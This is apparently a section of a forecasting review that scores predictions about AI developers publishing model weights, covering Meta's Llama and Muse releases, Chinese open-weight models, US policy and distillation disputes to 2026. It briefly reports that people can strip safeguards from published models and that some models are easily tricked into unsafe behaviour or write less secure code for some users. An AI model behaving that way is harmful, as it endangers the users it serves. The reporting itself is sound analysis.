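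The same year, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) made a forecast in its advice to a US task force on providing computing and data to academic researchers. It predicted that an increasing share of important AI research and development would use large models "accessible only through APIs", meaning services like the one for GPT-3. It expected that in many cases commercial interests and fears of misuse would keep developers from offering any other access, though it said the field was still far from working this way.

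GovAI was right that companies would build a great deal on closed models, but it gave no date or percentage, so the forecast can't be scored exactly. Researchers have also done much of their work on open-weight models, particularly when they need to alter a model or look inside it, and GovAI didn't mention that possibility. However, it said only that developers would "frequently" withhold weights, which is consistent with Meta and others publishing theirs. It gave commercial and safety motives equal weight, which made it more balanced than OpenAI's Charter.

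### What Cottier expected next

Cottier made the most explicit forecasts of the period, with separate ones for leaders and followers. He gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed, citing their incentives to keep their lead, protect valuable intellectual property, avoid regulators' attention, and reduce the harm and bad publicity from misuse.

He had some evidence that concerns about misuse were sincere. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told him that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" Google had not released its language models. But in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google gave the public access to a chatbot based on one of those models. Competition evidently outweighed some of Google's concerns about offering a service, though offering a service is a much smaller step than releasing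 weights.

Google was also the hardest developer for Cottier to predict, because it had published some models and withheld others. He was 65% confident that it would publish fewer of its best language models in future.

He expected different behaviour from the followers. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had all published in reaction to the leaders' secrecy, and he thought such reactions would continue for at least five years. He based this on two more specific forecasts:

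1. With 70% confidence, at least one developer would keep up with the best language models over those five years and want to spread their capabilities on purpose. Keeping up meant being able to match the best results within a year. He suggested Meta as a candidate, although it had taken about two years to match GPT-3.
2. With 80% confidence, people without access to the best models would stay frustrated, and a richer developer of this kind would respond by publishing out of generosity or because their complaints convinced it.

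If the second figure assumes the first forecast is true, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Cottier therefore considered the follower claim only slightly more likely to be false than true.

He also thought there was a more than 50% chance that these releases would decline substantially after five years. Either the leaders would be so far ahead that nobody willing to publish could match them, or the followers would decide that the best models had become too dangerous to publish.

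His forecasts about the leaders were largely accurate. OpenAI withheld most details of how it built GPT-4 in 2023. Google and DeepMind, which merged that year, have kept the weights of their main Gemini models private and published those of the smaller Gemma models. Neither the merger, which reduced the three developers to two, nor OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 made the leaders more open than they were before 2022, though a strict reader could count both against the forecasts.

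Cottier's forecast that a willing publisher would keep up runs until the end of 2027. It looked poor at first, because open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable...* (2023) asked whether the public would be able to download a match for the original GPT-4 before 2025, and the question resolved as yes. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1...*, asked on the same site whether an open-source model would be at the frontier at the start of each year, and the answers were no for 2024 and yes for 2025. The average lag was down to four months in early 2026, so the forecast looks much better than it did in its first year.

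These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Cottier's forecast | Confidence | Result so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three developers become more closed | 70% | True on most readings | 0.09 |
| Google publishes fewer of its best models | 65% | True | 0.12 |
| A willing publisher keeps within a year of the best | 70% | Likely true, after a slow start | 0.09 if true |
| Outsiders' frustration persuades it to publish | 80% | Publication happened, motive unclear | 0.04 if true |
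| Releases decline after five years | Over 50% | Cannot be judged before 2028 | None |

The fourth forecast was that followers would publish to satisfy frustrated researchers. They did publish, but they may have done so for their own benefit instead. Cottier knew that publishing could bring a developer reputation, talent, funding or users, and that outsiders might improve a published model and share the results. He thought the leaders' reasons for secrecy would outweigh these benefits.

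Cottier also gave an example of a stronger commercial motive. Nvidia had published its code for training large language models, which he said helped it sell chips because people who used the code needed hardware. He argued that Nvidia had no such reason to publish the trained model, and might even lose sales if customers no longer had to train their own. The argument made sense for Nvidia as he described it, but a company that earns its money from advertising or cloud computing might be glad to see customers save on training. Cottier did not apply the argument to Meta.

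Meta announced its first Llama model two months later, in February 2023. Cottier was right to name Meta as a likely publisher, though Meta's earlier release of OPT-175B made this easier to predict.

### Expectations elsewhere

Some forecasters had expected public models of GPT-3's size even sooner. In July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3, isinlor asked Metaculus users when a developer would first publish a model with at least 100 billion parameters that companies could use commercially (*When will a language model with at least 100B parameters be open...*, 2020). The combined prediction of 56 forecasters was 8 December 2021, about six and a half months before the actual date, 23 June 2022.

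On that day the Russian technology company Yandex released YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model licensed for commercial use. YaLM 100B presumably settled the question. Cottier didn't include it in his list of GPT-3-class models that anyone could download. It makes 2022 look less closed than his account suggests, because Yandex was a large company and, unlike Meta, did not restrict its biggest model to approved researchers.

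The question measured size rather than quality, so a poor model with enough parameters would have satisfied it. Even so, the forecasters plainly didn't assume that developers would keep all such models private, since they expected publication earlier than it happened.

They could hold that view and still expect OpenAI itself to stay closed. On another question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI open-source GPT-3 before 2024?*, 77 people gave a combined forecast of 1%, and OpenAI did not publish the model. The forecast's score is an almost perfect 0.0001, but it was an easy forecast if people made it near the deadline.

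In "AGI Ruin", a June 2022 essay on why he thought advanced AI would probably kill everyone, Yudkowsky also predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He expected this because graphics processors were everywhere and researchers kept improving and publishing their algorithms. He thought that weaker and weaker groups would gain the same ability over time.

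No one can score this conditional forecast until a developer has such a system. As a rough comparison, seven other companies or partnerships matched GPT-3 within two years without using anyone else's weights, so five in two years was a reasonable guess. Yudkowsky had rejected the claim about a lead, at least over a period of years, while arguing that a safe leader would have to stop everyone else before they caught up. He did not discuss followers who publish their weights, which would let the weaker groups catch up sooner than his reasons imply.

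Other writers assumed that one developer would have a lead, to examine what it should do with it. In a 2019 article for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually. If AI speeds up technology in general, a lead of a year or so could matter as much as a lead of decades once did. The argument works only if the leader can keep its advances to itself for that long, or use them much better than its rivals can.

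Holden Karnofsky put a number on the assumption in August 2022. He imagined an AI company called Magma, a name he took from a scenario Ajeya Cotra had published the month before. Magma believes it can, within a year, build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky supposed that Magma would have six months to two years to make its system safer before anyone else was likely to deploy transformative AI. He did not say that real companies would have this much time, so this report treats the figure as an assumption and does not score it.

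Karnofsky discussed how Magma might lose its lead, particularly if someone stole its model, and he recommended strong security. Security protects Magma's own weights but doesn't stop a competitor from building a similar model and releasing its weights. In early 2026, closed models led open-weight ones by an average of four months, which is less than the shortest lead Karnofsky considered for Magma.

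## 2023 to 2024: Meta's releases and the commercial case for them

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. This was stricter than its policy for OPT the year before, when anyone could download all but the largest version. Fortune (2023) noted that Meta had recently withdrawn another model, Galactica, after researchers found that it routinely produced biased or inaccurate information. The embarrassment may have made Meta more careful.

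The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan, and it spread through several AI communities, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta had given each approved researcher a complete copy, so a single rule-breaker was enough to leak the model. LLaMA was also more useful than OPT-175B. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and enthusiasts were soon running the smaller versions on home computers.

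The leak doesn't count against the follower claim, which covers only deliberate releases. It may have influenced later releases by showing Meta how many developers wanted such a model, but there is little evidence for this. In his opening remarks to investors about eight weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had released LLaMA "to researchers" and didn't mention the leak (Rev, *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). His arguments for openness came from much older projects. The view at the time in Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, was that Meta sensed an opportunity in open source but wasn't yet sure how to use it.

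### Two deliberate releases

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, telling investors that it had worked with Microsoft to offer the model for both research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and most companies could build products on them without paying. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 on similar terms, with the largest version having 405 billion parameters.

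| | LLaMA | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2023 | July 2023 | July 2024 |
| Parameters in largest version | 65 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Who could get the weights | Approved researchers | Anyone who accepted the licence | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| Commercial use | No | Yes, with a limit for very large companies | Yes, with a limit for very large companies |

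Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Zuckerberg explained the reason in an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said Meta didn't want to stop cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon from using Llama, but he thought Meta should get a share of the revenue if they resold it. He didn't know how much this would bring in and said it wasn't the main purpose.

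Llama 2's licence also barred users from training other large language models on the model's outputs. Llama 3.1's licence allowed this if developers put "Llama" in the new model's name. Meta had less reason than most companies to fear distillation, since anyone could copy the model.

In April 2024, while the 405-billion-parameter model was still in training, Meta (2024) told investors that it seemed on track to lead the industry on several benchmarks. It came fairly close. These are some of the percentages Meta reported at the release, alongside the best models then on sale from OpenAI and Anthropic:

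| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

When Meta released this Llama model, GPT-4o had been available for ten weeks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for five. Meta chose which test results to publish, and the model was clearly behind Claude in science. Even so, its release was the first strong counterexample to the follower claim among language models, because Meta was rich, it released the weights on purpose, and the model was close to the frontier by any ordinary standard.

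### Why Meta gave its models away

Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, with Llama 3.1, but he had already explained most of his reasons for releasing models openly to investors. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), he acknowledged that some people wondered how the company benefited from giving away the results of so much research and computing.

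Zuckerberg's most basic reason was that Meta had little to lose by releasing its models. In April 2023 he had told investors that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft or Amazon, was "not selling a cloud computing service" and so had no reason to keep such software private. He made a similar argument in the 2024 letter, saying that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. Advertising brought in $131.9 billion of the $133.0 billion in revenue from Meta's apps in 2023.

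Zuckerberg also expected releases to make AI cheaper for Meta to run. His favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server and data centre designs. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and prices fell. He said on the podcast that this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so it would again save billions if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more efficiently. In January 2025 he added that chip makers and software companies would adapt their products to Llama as more people used it, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*.

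Outsiders might also improve the models by finding security flaws or building tools. Meta could have had some of these benefits by using other people's open models instead of publishing its own, but Zuckerberg argued that it helps to own the standard. If the rest of the industry builds on Llama, Meta can use the industry's inventions in its products with little extra work. He called this benefit subtle, and outsiders can't easily measure it.

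Zuckerberg said openness helped Meta recruit researchers and developers because they wanted to work on open systems that many people would use. OpenAI's founders had privately made much the same argument in 2015, when they were the ones trying to catch up.

Zuckerberg spoke with the most feeling about independence. Apple and Google control the main smartphone systems, and he complained that Apple had stopped Meta from launching features several times. He didn't want a few companies with closed models to have the same power over what Meta could build with AI. But Meta could have avoided this by building its own model and keeping it private. Publishing the weights would help with this only if Meta also needed other developers to stay independent of its rivals, and Zuckerberg made that argument less fully.

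He thought Meta gave up little by publishing because other open models would be available anyway. This is a reasonable argument for one company, but every company that publishes can make it about the others. Shevlane and Dafoe had left it out of their analysis for that reason.

Zuckerberg also made a safety argument for release. He said he worried less about many people having AI than about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than everyone else. Altman and Musk had made a similar argument when they launched OpenAI. Zuckerberg gave the example of computer security, where a weak AI will usually fail to break into a system that a stronger AI protects.

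The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether biological weapons worked the same way, and pointed out that people could remove a published model's safeguards. Zuckerberg agreed that some would try and said he didn't know whether defence would win outside computer security. He mentioned leaving certain knowledge out of the training data. He also said he hadn't promised to release everything, and that Meta would hold a model back if it gained a capability that made release irresponsible.

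### Cheap complements

Investors were puzzled because they thought of the model as the product. *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky, explains why a company might treat it differently. Spolsky asked why large companies with a duty to their shareholders were spending so much on free software.

Complements are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. If flights to Miami become cheaper, more people fly there and need hotel rooms, so hotels can fill more rooms or charge more for them without improving them. A hotel owner therefore wants flights to be as cheap as possible.

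The price of a product falls furthest when many sellers offer versions that buyers can't tell apart, because none of them can charge much more than its costs. Economists call such a product a commodity. A company can gain by turning its complement into a commodity, even if doing so costs money. When IBM designed its personal computer, it published the details other firms needed to make add-on parts. Competition made the parts cheap, which helped IBM sell computers. But Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, was careful not to sell IBM an exclusive licence. Other firms copied the computer, computers became cheap too, and Microsoft made most of the money.

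Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994 to sell more of its web server software. Joel Spolsky thought IBM later funded open-source software because it was becoming a consulting company, and businesses that spend less on software have more to spend on consultants.

The strategy can also backfire. Sun Microsystems made its money from hardware, yet it promoted Java, a programming language that let the same program run on anybody's machine, which made Sun's own machines easier to replace. Spolsky also warned that free software still costs money, because people have to install it, learn it and convert their old files. Open weights have similar costs. A company that downloaded Llama 3.1 405B still needed a server with eight top-end graphics processors, even to run a compressed version.

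The pseudonymous essayist Gwern collected dozens of later cases in *Laws of Tech* and described the pattern more generally. A product such as a smartphone depends on many layers, including chips, an operating system, apps and a network. The product is worthless if any layer is missing, so there is no technical basis for dividing the money among the makers. A company does best if it dominates one layer while many weak companies compete in each of the others. It may therefore give away a product in another layer mainly to stop any other company from dominating that layer. Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple fits this defensive version better than it fits the story about hotels.

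Gwern applied the idea to AI. Companies that sell advertising or hardware, including Meta, Google and Nvidia, release large amounts of data, code and trained models, while companies that sell access to a model, such as OpenAI, release less. Bostrom had mentioned this reasoning about complementary assets in 2017 and set it aside.

Customers don't buy language models and advertising together, but the two are connected through Meta's apps. Zuckerberg expected AI to help people make posts, let small businesses answer customers automatically, and eventually produce advertisements from a description of what the advertiser wants. These features would give people more reason to use the apps and businesses more reason to advertise on them. However, Meta could get most of that benefit by using its own model privately, so the theory explains why Meta wanted AI to be cheap better than why it wanted AI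 to be cheap for everyone.

### When it pays to publish

Two hypothetical companies, Aster and Birch, illustrate how the decision depends on revenue. Aster, the leader, earns $20 billion a year selling access to its closed model. Birch, the follower, runs a large advertising business and could earn $400 million a year selling access to its model.

If either company publishes its weights, some customers will run the model themselves or buy access from a cheaper host. Suppose each company would lose 75% of its access revenue. But outside engineers would cut the cost of running the model by 5%, which would save $500 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year running it. Better tools and easier hiring would be worth another $200 million. Birch, but not Aster, would also gain $300 million in advertising revenue, because more businesses would use AI to create advertisements.

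| Yearly effect of publishing, in millions of dollars | Birch | Aster |
|---|---|---|
| Lost access revenue | −300 | −15,000 |
| Cheaper running costs | +500 | +500 |
| Better tools and easier hiring | +200 | +200 |
| More advertising | +300 | 0 |
| Total | +700 | −14,300 |

Birch should publish and Aster should not, although both would get nearly the same benefits. The table omits the cost of training the model because each company has already spent that money. When Patel asked Zuckerberg if he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

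The choice can be written as a rule. If R is the revenue a company could earn from access, c is the share it would lose by publishing, and G is everything it would gain elsewhere, it should publish when

G > cR.

Publishing stops being worthwhile once annual revenue, R, exceeds G/c. For Birch, that threshold is $1 billion divided by 0.75, or about $1.33 billion. If its model becomes popular enough to earn $2 billion a year, publishing would cost $1.5 billion and bring in only $1 billion, so Birch should keep the weights closed.

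Other companies' releases also change the calculation. Suppose Birch could earn that $2 billion, but a third company publishes an equally good model first. Most of Birch's customers now have a free alternative, so its possible revenue falls to $500 million. Publishing would cost it only $375 million of that, so publishing is worthwhile again if the gains are unchanged. One follower's release can therefore reduce the revenue the next follower would lose by publishing. But the gains may also shrink, because the first company to publish may already have set the standard.

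The table leaves out a great deal. Publishing is less attractive than it suggests, because a leader that publishes shows competitors how its best model works, and any company may face lawsuits or new laws if people misuse what it released. But Birch might count Aster's losses as a gain, particularly if it fears that Aster will move into advertising. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters saw Meta's policy this way, thinking the company had come late to AI and wanted to upset the market with a powerful free model.

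Publishing makes more sense for followers mainly because they usually earn less from selling access. But a company that is behind and has no other business may still lose by publishing. Gwern's example is Stability AI, which turned its own product into a commodity when it paid for the development of Stable Diffusion and then published it. Few people wanted the company's hosted service or its customised versions, and most of the profit went to specialised competitors and cheap cloud-computing firms.

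Mistral, a French start-up, had no advertising business like Meta's and published weights for a different reason. It needed to attract customers who had barely heard of it, so it released small models as free samples from September 2023. When it launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, in February 2024, it kept the weights private and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's. Openness helped Mistral mostly by attracting buyers for the models it hadn't published.

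### Meta changes course

In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that the goal of Llama 3 had been to make open source competitive with closed models, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", in remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. He apparently meant to keep releasing weights if Meta took the lead, which counts against the view that release was only a tactic for catching up. But such statements are easy to make before a company has the lead, and Meta never had to act on this one.

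Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and did badly. When Zuckerberg returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast that spring, Patel told him that Maverick, one of the new models, ranked only 35th on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. Closed models of the same class seemed to be beating Maverick on several major benchmarks. Zuckerberg replied that it had been a very good year for open source overall, and he warned against relying too much on some benchmarks.

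Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, writing in a post about "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source because of the risks from more advanced AI. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the company might be preparing to release less. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first major model since Llama 4, and kept the weights private.

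The closure lasted four months. On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions for helping foreign laboratories (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Meta also planned to publish a version of the more advanced Muse Spark within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026).

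Meta's competitive position doesn't explain these changes very well. Meta published Llama 3.1's weights when it was close to the leaders and kept Muse Spark's weights closed after falling behind with Llama 4, which is nearly the reverse of what a company would do if it published only because it was behind.

A better explanation may be that Meta had begun to think of the model as a product. Zuckerberg had said in the 2024 interview that publishing would be a harder decision if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would be "commoditizing" itself. In the terms of the example, R would have risen. A personal assistant for billions of users is much closer to a product than the early Llama models were, since Meta wasn't using LLaMA in any of its products when it announced the model. This explanation fits the timing, but the one Zuckerberg gave publicly in 2025 was about risk.

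His concern about risk may have been sincere, since he had said more than a year before Muse Spark that Meta would withhold a model it considered irresponsible to release. But Meta was promising to publish a version of Muse Spark only four months after the launch. Either the company had found a way to make that version safer, or it had changed its mind about the danger, or safety had never been its main reason for withholding the model.

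Meta may also have closed its models because openness had stopped working. A disappointing model attracts few developers, and a company that isn't setting the standard gets fewer of the benefits Zuckerberg had listed. Alexandr Wang, the new head of AI, may have wanted to start again with fewer commitments. Gwern describes a reversal in another industry. Wizards of the Coast, which owns Dungeons & Dragons, let other publishers use its rules freely in 2000 and tried to tighten the licence in 2022, after the game had become far more popular, but a revolt by publishers forced it to back down. Unlike Meta, Wizards of the Coast was in a strong position when it tried to close.

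The return has at least as many explanations. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* asked whether Meta was mainly after personal computers or influence in Washington. There was evidence for both, since Meta had worked with AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia to make Muse Glimmer run well on their machines, and Zuckerberg's essay made recommendations to the US government. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) described the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and had lobbied the government for help against competitors that distil them. Meta also had to compete with Chinese companies that published models for their own reasons.

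Muse Glimmer is weak evidence for any of these theories. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from the larger Muse model (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Google and OpenAI also publish small models while selling access to stronger ones, so a company can do this whether it is leading or following. Meta compared Muse Glimmer with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which were about the same size and already available to download, so it could hardly have charged much for its own model. That may be why Meta used the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no special limit for large companies. Willison (2026) considered it a clear improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

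Muse Spark 1.2, the version Meta promised to publish next, is a better test because it is powerful enough that Meta might expect to profit from keeping it closed.

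## 2025 to 2026: Chinese releases and the interests of governments

When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, the best models that anyone could download already came from China. China's lead began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of its R1 model.

### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek trained R1 as a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had shown the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier and had hidden most of its reasoning from users. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Within a week R1 ranked third on Chatbot Arena.

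R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of its network is divided into separate sections, called experts, and each word passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion on any given word. It therefore needs much less computing, although the machine must still have enough memory to hold every expert. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and expressly allowed people to train other models on its outputs.

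Alibaba followed in April 2025 with Qwen3, a family of models with up to 235 billion parameters, under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It did not release the weights of its strongest models, sold under the name Max. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, published the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. K2's licence adds to the MIT text only the condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. K2 ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena and first among open-weight models.

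A year later the Chinese companies were closer to the top. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives the mid-July 2026 standings on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was fourth, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Moonshot released K3 as a service on 16 July and published the weights later that month. Until the weights came out, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was the highest-ranked model with public weights, ahead of models from DeepSeek and MiniMax.

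Three days after K3 appeared, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights too. The model was second only to Fable 5 in Alibaba's own assessment.

These releases are stronger evidence against the follower claim than Llama 3.1 was, because several companies made them repeatedly over eighteen months. But few people can run the largest models themselves. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice what a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors can hold. Most users of these models therefore rely on a hosting company, though they can choose which one.

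### Why the companies published

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his reasons for releasing models openly in an interview with the Chinese technology publication 36Kr in July 2024, six months before R1 made him famous. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that even OpenAI's closed approach couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned. He said the company lost little by publishing, and engineers found it rewarding when others built on their work. He described open source as more cultural than commercial, and expected it to earn DeepSeek respect and attract talented people.

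Liang could think this way because High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. He said in the same interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the American ban on exports of advanced chips was. His account is fairly good evidence of his motives because he gave it before anyone needed an explanation for R1. Ilya Sutskever gave a similar reason in January 2016, when he told OpenAI's other founders that sharing everything helped the company recruit.

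Moonshot also had to consider customers. It had no large cloud business abroad, and few foreign companies had heard of it. After the K2 release, Justin Wong, one of its engineers, wrote that the first reason for publishing the weights was reputation, since a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention. He added that outsiders had adapted the model to new hardware within a day, and that publishing forced the company to meet a higher technical standard because others had to be able to reproduce its results.

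Publishing the weights also helps a company that doesn't have enough chips to serve its users. If it pauses subscriptions, as Moonshot has done, the customers it turns away can still use the model through another company.

A made-up example shows how much a chip shortage can change the decision. Suppose customers would pay a company $1 billion a year for access, but it has only enough chips to serve $300 million of that demand. If it publishes the weights and 60% of the customers move to other hosts, $400 million of demand remains, so the company still sells everything it can supply. Under the rule G > cR, a company should publish if its other gains (G) exceed the revenue it would lose (cR). Here cR is zero until more than 70% of the customers leave. The real loss is probably larger, because competing hosts also bring prices down. If this company has to cut its prices by a third, it loses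 $100 million a year. It might accept that loss to become known around the world, but a company with plenty of chips would lose much more.

The price of using a published model falls a long way. According to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute think tank, cloud companies including Amazon and Microsoft can all offer the same model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. The paper attributes the success of Chinese models mainly to low prices.

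Open weights also reassure foreign customers who don't want to send their data to a company in China, since they can run the model on their own machines or choose a host they trust. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese companies gained trust, users and recognition this way but gave up revenue. Control over hosting does less to address risks from the model itself. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent tests found that Chinese models are much easier than American ones to trick into unsafe behaviour, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

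Investors are another audience for these releases. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A high-ranking model that anyone can test is hard for investors to dismiss, though a closed model could impress them too.

Alibaba's position is more like Meta's, because it has large businesses apart from AI. It also runs China's biggest cloud-computing service, and free models give customers a reason to rent its machines.

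### The American response

R1 caused alarm in the United States, where many people had assumed that export controls on chips would keep Chinese companies further behind. On 31 January 2025 Sam Altman said on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the top priority. At the end of March OpenAI announced that it would publish the weights of a language model, which it had not done since GPT-2.

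The Trump administration published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The plan argued that open models help start-ups and let organisations work with data too sensitive to send to another company. It also said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become the standard in some industries and in academic research worldwide, so the United States needed leading open models founded on American values. It recommended helping researchers and start-ups get computing power and testing Chinese models for censorship, but left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

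OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and can run on a single 80-gigabyte processor, and the smaller can run on a good laptop. OpenAI said the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of its cheaper closed reasoning models. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much better model, and kept its weights private.

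OpenAI had postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back. To simulate an attacker, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model on biology and computer-hacking tasks. They concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. They also found that it added little to the biology capabilities of open-weight models already available, including Chinese ones. OpenAI had used similar reasoning when it released the second version of GPT-2 in 2019. A rival's release can weaken both the safety argument and the commercial argument for withholding a model.

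OpenAI promised its release almost four months before the Action Plan came out, so the plan probably didn't cause it. DeepSeek is a likelier cause, although OpenAI may have been considering the idea before R1. The plan did make it easier to present publishing weights as a service to the country.

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, which gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. The US government later removed the controls, but *Open or Closed*, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations, describes them as a new source of uncertainty for closed American models. It notes that Zhipu and Moonshot released very capable open models at almost the same time.

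On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, arguing that American leadership depends on spreading AI through the economy as well as on building the most powerful models. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral among the signatories. Hindustan Times' editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* (2026) reports that nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, backed the letter's call for no new restrictions.

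Many of the signatories had an obvious interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models than if a few laboratories serve everyone. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because opposing restrictions on open weights didn't oblige them to publish their best models. The letter is therefore better evidence of the government policy the companies wanted than of their release plans.

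Anthropic didn't sign. According to the *Hindustan Times* editorial, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on open-weight models but wanted chip controls, compulsory safety tests and action against distillation. The newspaper objected that these measures favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. Chip controls do, and action against distillation probably does too, since a company short of chips has more to gain from distilling other companies' models. Safety tests less clearly favour those companies, because closed models would also be tested. Testing an open-weight model before release also makes sense because the developer can't correct downloaded copies afterwards.

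### The dispute over distillation

The letter called distillation an ordinary technique, and most of the companies that signed it train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way, using its own larger model. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation soon after the R1 release. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among those responsible. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation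 explains K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's architecture.

Outsiders can't easily check either account, because only the American companies have records of who used their models and only the Chinese companies know what they trained on. Both accounts could also be partly true, since distillation and architecture matter most at different stages of training.

Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes most of the computing power. Post-training then improves its performance on particular tasks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks blocking distillation mostly affects post-training and so delays the smaller updates between major models.

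Anthropic's figure fits this view. If each of the 200 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), the total would be 200 billion tokens, just over half a percent of the roughly 36 trillion Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. The exchanges could still be very valuable in post-training, which needs far less text but of much higher quality.

Some evidence suggests that the defences work. A person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November 2026. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and new models are often late for other reasons.

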